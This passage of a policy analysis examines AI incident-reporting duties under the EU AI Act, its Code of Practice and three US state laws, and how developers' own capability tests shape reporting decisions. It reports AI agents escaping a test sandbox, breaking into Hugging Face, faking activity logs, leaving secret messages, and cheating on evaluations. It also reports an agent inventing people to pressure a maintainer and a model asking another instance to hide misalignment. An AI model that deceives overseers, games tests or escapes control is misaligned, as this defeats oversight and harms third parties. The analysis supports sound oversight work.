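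A signatory must report if it establishes a causal link between its model and the harm, or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". The Code doesn't quantify this likelihood, but a suspicion is normally weaker than the "reasonable belief" that starts the reporting period in New York and Illinois. The lower standard applies only to causation, so it doesn't settle whether a developer must report when it knows exactly what its model did but doubts that the harm was serious.

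The Code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fits oddly with the Act, because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. One solution is to treat the category only as a deadline. A cyberattack that seriously harms property is already a serious incident, and the Code shortens the time for reporting it from 15 days to five. On this reading, providers still do not have to report a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody.

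The wording of Measure 9.3 supports a broader reading. Signatories promise to report if their model's involvement led to a serious breach, and the measure does not mention further harm. The glossary's definition of exfiltration covers the removal of weights by the model itself or by any unauthorised actor. A signatory that does not report such a theft is relying on a conflict clause to avoid the ordinary meaning of its promise. If the broader reading is right, the AI Office should receive a report of stolen weights within days, whereas the three states require no report until someone has died or been injured.

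Signatories do not have to file a separate report for a near miss, but Hennis notes that a near miss can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their Model Report, a document on the model's risks that they send to the AI Office. A company that decides not to report a near miss may therefore still have to disclose the weakness behind it. The state laws contain no requirement this specific.

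The Commission also published a form for incidents involving general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It follows the list in Commitment 9. According to act legal, one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The form is useful to a company that has decided to report, but it does not help a company decide whether to report.

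### Providers that have not signed

Article 55 requires a provider to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not it has signed the Code. A provider that has not signed has made no commitment to meet the Code's fixed deadlines. It also need not report a cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day category, unless the breach caused one of the harms in Article 3(49). This gives a company that expects to suffer or cause such breaches a modest reason not to sign.

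The European Commission has a channel for non-signatories to report how they intend to comply with the Act. The AI Office would probably treat the Code's deadlines as a guide to what "undue delay" means, since the Act gives no other figures for models, but this is a guess. Even for signatories, the Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### How the Commission reads "indirectly", "serious" and "irreversible"

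The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems gives the most detailed official reading of Article 3(49). The Commission opened a consultation on the draft with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), dated 26 September. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus then postponed the duties the guidance explains, and it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final text. The draft explicitly excludes Article 55, so a frontier developer can use it only by analogy. Both duties use the same definition, however, so "serious" should presumably mean the same for a recruitment tool as for the model inside it.

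The European Commission applies a counterfactual test for causation, under which an incident caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The link can pass through another person's decision. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading and gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. If a chatbot gives a poisoner a recipe, applying the test means judging whether he would have managed without it, which is hard without knowing how much the model helps people with such tasks.

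The draft limits causation to intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". That limit may protect the maker of a narrow product whose customer uses it in a bizarre way. It protects the provider of a general-purpose model much less, because that provider can foresee a very wide range of misuse and has often tested for the worst of it.

The counterfactual test also works badly when several systems contribute to one harm. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes a single system and a single occurrence. It cites pricing algorithms in the German fuel market that reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. If prices would have risen even with any one of those algorithms switched off, every provider could say that its own system caused nothing. The problem is smaller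 when every agent runs on the same developer's model, because the Code's test concerns the model's involvement, not each agent's.

The meaning of "serious" varies with the type of harm:

- Health: a condition that puts someone in hospital can qualify, as can a temporary impairment of a bodily function.
- Infrastructure: examples include an imminent threat to life, the destruction of key infrastructure and "disruption in social and economic activities". Almost any long power cut would cause the last of these.
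- Property: damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. The amount is "not decisive", although it should exceed 5% of the purchase price.
- Fundamental rights: Article 3(49) does not use the word "serious" here, but the Commission would require a significant interference with rights "on a large scale".

Applied alone, the property test would cover a robot that destroys a €500 lawnmower, but the Commission also asks providers, in a footnote, to consider the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm. The draft's section on property does not mention data or the cost of rebuilding a compromised network, which are the most likely losses when an AI agent attacks a company. On fundamental rights, the Commission justifies its narrower reading as a way to avoid reports that require no action from the authorities. That reason is sensible, but the words "on a large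 scale" are not in the Act, and a court might not add them.

The requirement that a disruption be "irreversible" excludes most attacks on infrastructure. A disruption qualifies if, for example, it forces the operator to rebuild physical infrastructure, destroys records that nobody can reliably restore, or disables a power substation that would take years to replace. If ransomware shuts down a hospital's computers for a week and the staff then restore everything from backups, the disruption was serious but reversible. The attack would still be a serious incident if a patient died because of the shutdown. If the provider can't tell after two days whether a disruption is irreversible, the European Commission still wants an initial report.

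The draft form that accompanies the guidance, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), includes both the date of detection and the date on which the manufacturer became aware that the incident was reportable. An authority could compare the two dates to see how long the manufacturer took to decide that an incident was reportable, but only for incidents that the manufacturer did report.

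Article 73 also has exemptions. If other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of a listed high-risk system, the AI Act requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission's example of such an infringement is a system that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage and systematically picks low-income areas. Unlike the American equivalence clauses, this exemption does not require an agency to designate another standard or the company to file a declaration, so the authority has no list of the providers that rely on it.

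### Testing the Hugging Face argument

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made it reportable but that future incidents may not be. The text of the Act and the Code supports the warning about future incidents more strongly than the claim about this one.

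The choice of models strengthens the case for reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. If Sol was already on the EU market, it was a general-purpose model under the Act, and the exclusions for testing before release could not cover it. The Commission also counts further development after release as part of a model's lifecycle, so it should not matter that OpenAI was running an internal test.

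It is harder to tell whether the type of harm qualifies. A break-in at a software company does not in itself cause a death or irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, so under Article 3(49) the duty would depend on whether the attack seriously harmed property or infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection rules. However, OpenAI has signed the Code, whose five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks. The company had to report under the broader reading of that category, but under the narrower reading the answer depends on how much damage the attack did.

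If only the unreleased model had been running, and it came from a new pre-training run, OpenAI could have argued that Article 55 did not yet apply to it, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack. The best counterargument is that Commitment 9 covers the whole lifecycle, which the Commission dates from the start of pre-training, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act, and this one defers to the Act's definitions. A company that then abandoned the model would have a stronger argument, because it would never have placed the model on the market. Whether the same attack was reportable could therefore depend on which models the engineers had chosen for the test.

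The exception for testing in real-world conditions seems aimed at deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it probably does not bring an agent's escape onto the internet back within the Act. One could argue that it does, because the agent is no longer in a laboratory. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that mandatory reporting cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. An express rule of that kind would settle whether the Act covers such escapes.

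OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office does not prove that it had to. In September the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report about another episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki, but did not name the provision behind the filing. Hennis doubts that this event met the definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a wiki with agents' chatter falls far short of serious harm to property. A company may prefer to report a doubtful case, especially since a recital in the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

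### Deciding on a particular event

For a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the decision comes down to a few steps.

1. Identify the model. If it is on the EU market, or comes from the same pre-training run as one that is, Article 55 applies. If it is a new and unreleased model, the duty is doubtful, and a decision not to report depends on rejecting the Commission's broader view of the lifecycle.
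2. Compare the result with the four harms in Article 3(49). A signatory of the Code should also ask whether there was a serious cybersecurity breach.
3. Ask whether the model contributed. A reasonable suspicion is enough for a signatory, and a non-signatory would be unwise to wait for proof.
4. Count from the day the company became aware of the model's involvement, and use the shortest deadline that applies. If it is still unclear whether the harm was serious or irreversible, send an incomplete report and update it.

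Suppose a criminal uses a released model to write ransomware, which locks the computers of a clinic in Ghent in May 2027. The clinic has to send a patient elsewhere, and she dies on the way. The developer, a signatory, reads about the case in the news. On Friday 7 May its staff find the malware in the criminal's chat history, and they doubt he could have written it himself. The company would have ten days to report the death alone, but it has only five to report a serious cyberattack, so the first report is due on Wednesday 12 May. If the company files it that day, an update is due by 9 June. If the incident is resolved on 1 July, the final report is due by 30 August. None of the three American states would require a report, because the attack killed one person and the criminal was directing the model throughout.

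In another invented case, a retailer in Lyon gives a coding agent access to its order database, and the agent deletes the database by mistake. The retailer's engineers restore it from a backup that afternoon, but the company loses €40,000 in sales. The developer can reasonably decide not to report this, because nobody was hurt, the database was recovered, and the agent had permission to access it, so there was no security breach. If the backup had failed and the retailer had permanently lost its records, the harm to property might well have been serious, and a signatory would have had 15 days to report it.

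## How the developer's own capability measurements shape the decision

Under the EU rules, a developer mostly decides whether to report an incident by looking at the harm it has done. In California, New York and Illinois, an incident that harmed nobody is reportable only if a model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". That risk depends on what the model can do. To assess it, the developer's staff will usually consult capability evaluations that their own colleagues designed, ran and scored before the incident.

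### Where the law depends on what a model can do

All three acts define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, but they set no numerical threshold for either word. A safety researcher might find a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a model contributes to the deaths of 50 people intolerable, while a product manager might consider it remote, and the acts provide no way to settle the disagreement.

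Capability measurements can affect the reporting decision even after a disaster. Suppose a model helps someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 60 people, although its developer's tests had found it too weak at chemistry to be useful. The mass-harm branch covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises, so the developer could argue that this risk was not foreseeable and that it therefore has nothing to report. The argument is poor, because "foreseeable" normally covers what a careful developer would have expected, regardless of what this one measured. Still, only a company with weak tests could make it.

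California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer, not the state, sets the thresholds, and the act has no rules on how to run the tests. A frontier developer with less revenue need not publish a framework, but it must apply the same definition of an incident.

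The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also leaves the thresholds to the developer, but with more conditions. Signatories define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached. Signatories must also justify the tiers and add a safety margin for errors such as weak testing.

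OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for each type of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the flagship Sol, as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI did not write these levels to match the legal definition. A model below High can still contribute to $1 billion of damage, and a High model can misbehave without making a catastrophe more likely. Someone has to decide how the levels relate to the legal definition, and the acts don't explain how to do this.

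### From a test score to a decision not to report

In the logging case, an agent disabled a monitoring tool and then claimed in its summary that logging had run throughout. Suppose the developer mainly worries that the model could carry out a devastating cyberattack if it escaped supervision. The developer might then reason as follows (the numbers are invented for illustration).

1. Choose a test. The evaluation team picks 40 simulated company networks for the model to break into. A quiz on hacking techniques would have been cheaper but would have measured knowledge, not skill.
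2. Elicit the behaviour. Engineers give the model standard hacking tools, switch off its safety filters and allow one attempt at each network.
3. Score the attempts. The model breaks into 16 networks. In three others it gets the target file by exploiting a bug in the test software, which the team counts as failure. The score is 40%.
4. Compare the score with the threshold. The company's framework treats a model as dangerous if it breaks into at least half the networks, so this one passes.
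5. Carry the result into the incident assessment. Reviewers read that the model is below the cyber threshold, conclude that its deception cannot have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and close the file.

Every choice was honest and defensible, but other choices would have been defensible too. Suppose a set-up error made six of the networks impossible to break into, and the three exploits happened on the other networks.

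| Method | Score | Result against the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 of 40 (40%) | Below |
| Leave out the six faulty networks | 16 of 34 (47%) | Below |
| Also count the three exploits as successes | 19 of 34 (56%) | Above |
| Also allow five attempts at each network | 27 of 34 (79%) | Above |

The reviewers in step 5 probably see only the label "below threshold" and not this table, which has the information they would need to judge how much to trust the label.

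Step 5 also has a weakness, because companies usually use framework thresholds to decide whether they can release a model with its current safeguards, but incident reviewers need to know what the model could do after getting round those safeguards, with the tools and access it had at the time of the incident. An internal coding agent may have passwords and network access that it didn't have in the test.

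### How scoring rules changed one result 24-fold

The scoring problem came up in June 2026, when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

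| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and the 270 hours at nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most, so that choice isn't neutral. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

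METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend.

The right scoring rule depends on what the developer wants to know. An answer obtained by cheating is a failure if the developer is testing whether Sol can do two weeks of programming honestly. But if the test is meant to show whether Sol could subvert the developer's controls, finding a hole in the test environment closely resembles the dangerous skill, and marking it as a failure discards the best evidence. A developer that copies the standard score into an incident assessment is therefore reporting a measure of productivity where the law requires an assessment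 of danger.

### Weak elicitation

A model's score depends on how hard testers try to draw out its capabilities. Signatories of the EU Code promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what a relevant attacker could manage, and to test the model with the tools it will have in normal use. California's act contains no such standard.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practice of eight developers with the Code's standard. One method it records, "pass@5", credits a model if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67). Both figures are correct, but the single-attempt figure is the better guide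 to an attack that alerts the defenders as soon as it fails, and the five-attempt figure is the better guide to an agent that can work unnoticed for a week. The five-attempt figure suits the logging case, because the agent had just disabled the monitoring that would have detected it.

If testers leave safety filters on, a low score may similarly show only that the filters work. METR received what OpenAI calls a "railfree" version of Sol, which lacks these filters. That version is most relevant to internal use, because a developer's own researchers may work with models that lack the public product's filters.

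Elicitation also goes out of date. A company might test a model in March and, by September, be running it inside much better agent software. The Code partly addresses this by requiring continuous assessment throughout a model's life, but the routine checks between full assessments can be "lighter-touch" evaluations that don't have to meet the Code's elicitation standards. An incident during training may well happen when only those lighter results exist.

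### Faulty tests and models that recognise a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered a faulty test in July 2026 while investigating an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which some task prompts were misconfigured, making the challenge wrongly appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the intended scope. An error like this can lower the agent's hacking score, because the agent gives up on the intended route, and raise its rate of rule-breaking, because breaking the rules appears to be the only way to finish. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain the agents' behavior, since in some runs agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

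A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. It could hold back its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than usual. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting on the real internet, and describes the evidence as mixed. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

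Relying on capability tests is a particular problem for the deception branch, because a model that deceives its developer may also have held back in the tests. In the logging case, the developer would dismiss the incident by pointing to test results showing that the model isn't very capable. But the falsified log summary is evidence that the model will deceive its developer when that helps it finish a task. The more serious the deception, the less the developer can rely on the test results to treat it as harmless.

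METR was reassured that Sol's misconduct was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since those models may only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Fewer incidents could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding its misconduct, and standard tests before release can't show which. METR thinks finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

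### What a clean result proves

A capability test is stronger evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails. A single unaided break-in proves that the model can break into that network, but even a hundred failed attempts show only that it didn't under those conditions. For behaviour such as disabling a monitor, the developer needs to know how often it happens, and small tests are bad at ruling out low rates.

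Suppose a developer runs its agent 100 times and never sees it tamper with logging. If the true rate of tampering were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 2.95%, found by solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit.

A 3% ceiling sounds low until the model goes to work. Imagine that 1,000 engineers each start 20 agent sessions a day.

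| Clean test runs | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Most tampering expected in 20,000 daily sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 590 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 6 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. A developer that reported 590 expected incidents a day on this basis would be badly misreading its data. But the developer would also be wrong to write that testing had "shown" that the model does not tamper with logs, because even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would expect two cases a day.

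The calculation assumes that the test resembles real work, that one run doesn't influence another, and that the testers notice every case. If they notice only half the cases, 100 clean runs are consistent with a true rate of nearly 6%. Adding runs doesn't correct for an unrealistic test.

AISI's July incident shows how these assumptions fail. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

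AISI attributes two of the actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. The intervals below are exact two-sided binomial intervals calculated from those counts. (On the same two-sided basis, the ceiling for 100 clean runs would be 3.6%.)

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
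| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The overall rate of 8% depends on how often AISI ran each model, so it doesn't describe any particular one. The clean record of the other five models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because 44 runs across five models is about nine runs each.

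Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity, so the incident may be closer to one event with several consequences than to ten separate events.

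The test conditions were very different from those of a public chatbot. AISI gave the agents open internet access and a very hard task, and disabled the developers' cyber filters. Nobody told the agents to leave real people alone. Multiplying 8% by the number of people who use these models would therefore make no sense. But AISI notes that open internet access and disabled filters had been common in frontier evaluations, so the result is much more relevant to an AI company's research department, where many of the hardest reporting decisions will arise. Even there, a developer that used it to estimate the risk from routine coding agents would be guessing, because the result comes from one challenge over a few days.

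### When a developer assumes the worst

A company that distrusts its capability measurements can act as if the worse result were true. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September the company designated Astra its first model at that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If OpenAI had waited for proof before strengthening its controls, it would have worked with a Critical model under weaker ones for more than three weeks.

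This kind of caution shifts the burden of proof, so evaluators must show that a model isn't dangerous rather than that it is. The reporting laws do not clearly shift the burden in the same way. An incident must "demonstrate" increased risk, and a developer could argue that failing to rule out a risk does not meet that standard.

If Astra had falsified its logs in mid-August, OpenAI would already have been tightening its controls because the model might be capable of devastating attacks. It would have been hard to defend closing the incident file because this capability was unproven, particularly under New York's and Illinois's reasonable-belief test, which does not require proof. Although a precautionary label is not a legal finding, it shows which risks the company took seriously at the time.

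A cautious assessment can also discourage reporting. If a developer measures "increased" risk against its own last assessment, and that assessment already assumed the worst, the developer may conclude that no incident can increase the risk. But the assessment concerned the model's capabilities. An unprompted deception is new evidence about how the model will behave, so the estimated risk can rise even if the capability estimate stays the same.

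### Models judged by comparison with another

Signatories of the EU Code must normally test a model themselves and have independent external evaluators test it too. They can skip the external evaluation for a particular systemic risk if they judge the model "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. In that case, they also don't have to give external evaluators free access to the model after release to study that risk.

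The comparison has three conditions. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must be no known difference between the two models, for example in their safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. The signatory must justify all this to the AI Office in its Model Report.

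A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude models. If a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can apply similar safeguards to the other two and do much less work on them. This is sensible, because repeating a month of weapons tests on a smaller and weaker model would teach the company very little.

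Any mistake in the assessment of the larger model carries over to the smaller one. If weak elicitation made Opus look harmless, Haiku looks harmless too, even though no one has tested it thoroughly. Lightweight benchmarks may also miss the relevant difference in capability. If both models score 98%, the test is too easy to show which is more capable.

The reference model must usually have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, which prevents a long chain of models that are each compared only with the one before. But a model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without that assessment if the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

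The provision reduces testing for models compared with a reference model, but developers must still report incidents. With less testing, a developer may know less about its model when an incident happens. If a customer uses the smaller model to attack a hospital, for example, the developer may have only benchmark scores and an analogy with the reference model to judge how much the smaller model helped. If an incident involves the reference model and casts doubt on its safety, the comparison no longer justifies reduced testing for any model that relied on it. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the missing assessments, while the Code's deadlines for a first incident report run from two to 15 days.

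### Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use

California receives some information about models that a company uses only internally. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The developer writes the summary itself and, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, submits it through the same portal as incident reports.

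SB 53 does not list what a large developer's summary of its risk assessments for internal use must include. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. For internal use, a company could send a detailed account of its tests, scoring rules and doubts, or two paragraphs stating that it found no unacceptable risk, and either might count as a "summary". The act also does not require the company to mention incidents that it examined and decided not to report.

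The developer also has considerable control over the timing of its summaries. It can replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable" one by notifying Cal OES in writing, and the act does not require the agency's approval. "Reasonable" must set some limit, since a summary every five years would defeat the purpose, but a developer could plausibly defend a six-month schedule by tying it to its own cycle of assessments. Its published framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, and it must follow that framework, but it largely decides how often the assessments take place.

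In the logging case, a quarterly summary might reach Cal OES anywhere from a few weeks to nearly three months after the incident. It would reveal the problem only if the company had reassessed the catastrophic risk and chosen to mention what prompted the reassessment. A company that decided the episode was trivial would have little reason to do either. The summaries are still somewhat useful to an official who later hears about the case, because they record what the company claimed about its model at the time.

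Outsiders cannot make that comparison. According to the California Assembly committee's September analysis, amendments removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules and replaced them with confidential summaries. The act exempts those summaries from public records requests, and only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know can see reports on internal use. The agency's annual public report covers incidents the agency has reviewed, so the summaries do not have to appear there, even in anonymous form.

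SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would probably cover an honest summary of a test that later proved faulty. A company that reported finding no danger, knowing its test was too weak to detect it, would have trouble meeting either condition.

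### Why developers measure their own models

The practical case for having the developer measure capabilities is stronger than it first appears, largely because of the reporting deadlines. The Code treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as an appropriate period for most evaluations. This is longer than any fixed deadline for a first report in California, New York, Illinois or the Code itself. An outside evaluator who started work on the day of an incident would normally finish after the report was due. Whoever does the testing, incident reviewers will have to rely mainly on existing results.

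The developer's staff can also examine unreleased models, versions without filters, private reasoning traces and the exact software the agent was using. Outsiders can get some of this access, as METR did, but only if the company agrees. Frontier companies also hold much of the relevant technical expertise, as Singer and colleagues observe in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

SB 53 was meant to combine trust in the companies with public verification, but critics think it delivers mostly trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act holds companies to their own commitments but "lacks verification". In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the working group whose advice shaped the act drew on examples from consumer products and energy to recommend using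 industry's expertise alongside independent checks on its safety claims. The report also acknowledges that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. This worsens the conflict of interest when companies evaluate their own models, because a company can pick the most convenient of several methods that experts would accept.

Developers have some incentive not to understate their models' capabilities, because they want customers to believe the models are extremely capable. They also want regulators to believe the models aren't dangerous, but in cybersecurity, capability and danger are nearly the same thing. A company that advertises its model as the best hacker on the market cannot easily tell an attorney general that the model lacks the skill to do serious damage. This restrains claims about released models, but has little effect on claims about unreleased models that the company has not yet advertised.

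Reviewers face the most pressure after an incident, when they know which answer would let the company avoid filing a report. They can favor that answer without falsifying anything, for example by rerunning a test with fewer attempts or finding a reason to exclude an unfavorable result. This is much harder if the company fixed its test, scoring rule and threshold before the incident, though reviewers can still argue about what the score means.

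Outside evaluators lack the developer's financial interest in the result, but they also make mistakes. AISI, a government body with no model to sell, misconfigured its prompts and had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR understood OpenAI's review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions afterward. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, and its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models rested partly on scores OpenAI supplied.

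## A worked case: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California had the only state incident-reporting law in force at the time, and on 10 August a state official said the attack had not reached the reporting threshold. OpenAI and others published accounts of the attack anyway, so outsiders can check the official's conclusion against the facts, which they usually can't do when an event goes unreported.

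### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had limited the models' internet access to one internal service. The models escaped through a flaw in that service. By OpenAI's account, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) gives a slightly different main motive, to understand how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but had not told them to leave the test or attack a real company.

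Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Citing METR, it also says that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports a total of about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, so the longer period may include the agents' actions before they got in.

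Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). The victim had therefore announced the breach before the developer knew it had an incident to classify.

If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, discovery would have depended on OpenAI's own monitoring. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki that month, and the public didn't learn of it until Reuters reported it in early September.

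### Three branches that fail for lack of harm

The official was Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES. He told a hearing on privacy and consumer protection that the hack "did not meet the threshold". In the remarks Mission Local quotes, he did not say which condition the hack failed to meet, but this is easy to work out for three of the four branches.

The weights branch requires a death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody.

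The attack meets part of the mass-harm branch. The branch's list of dangerous conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. But the harm fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Under the loss-of-control branch, OpenAI would find it hard to deny that it had lost control of hundreds of agents attacking another company, but again nobody was hurt.

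LawAI, a legal research institute, also concludes that these three branches do not apply. It sympathises with readers who find this an "exceptionally high bar" for a duty as light as filing a report.

### Whether a hacking test excuses deception

The remaining branch is deception, which KQED's account omits when it describes the law as limited to incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. The evaluation exclusion applies only to a test designed to elicit the deception itself, so whether it applies here depends on what the evaluation was for and which behaviour is at issue. KQED's account instead treats the exclusion as settling the question because OpenAI was running a safety evaluation when its models escaped.

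It helps to take the agents' conduct apart.

| What the agents did | Did the test aim to elicit it? | Did it deceive OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked targets inside the test | Yes | No |
| Left the test environment | No, although it took the skill under test | Not by itself |
| Left one another secret messages | Apparently not | Probably, if the purpose was to avoid monitoring |
| Faked parts of their activity logs | Apparently not | Yes |
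| Broke into Hugging Face | No | No, because the target was another company |

This branch requires deception aimed at the developer, so the break-in matters mainly as evidence of how dangerous the agents were. The faked logs are the best reason to think that OpenAI had a reportable incident, though they would hardly have made the news on their own. They closely resemble the invented logging case.

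OpenAI could argue that a hacking test invites a model to get around security, that the test environment was itself a security measure, and that the company had switched off the filters to see what the models would do. Concealment is also part of hacking, since competent intruders cover their tracks. On this view, the agents showed the behaviour the test was meant to bring out, but did so in the wrong place.

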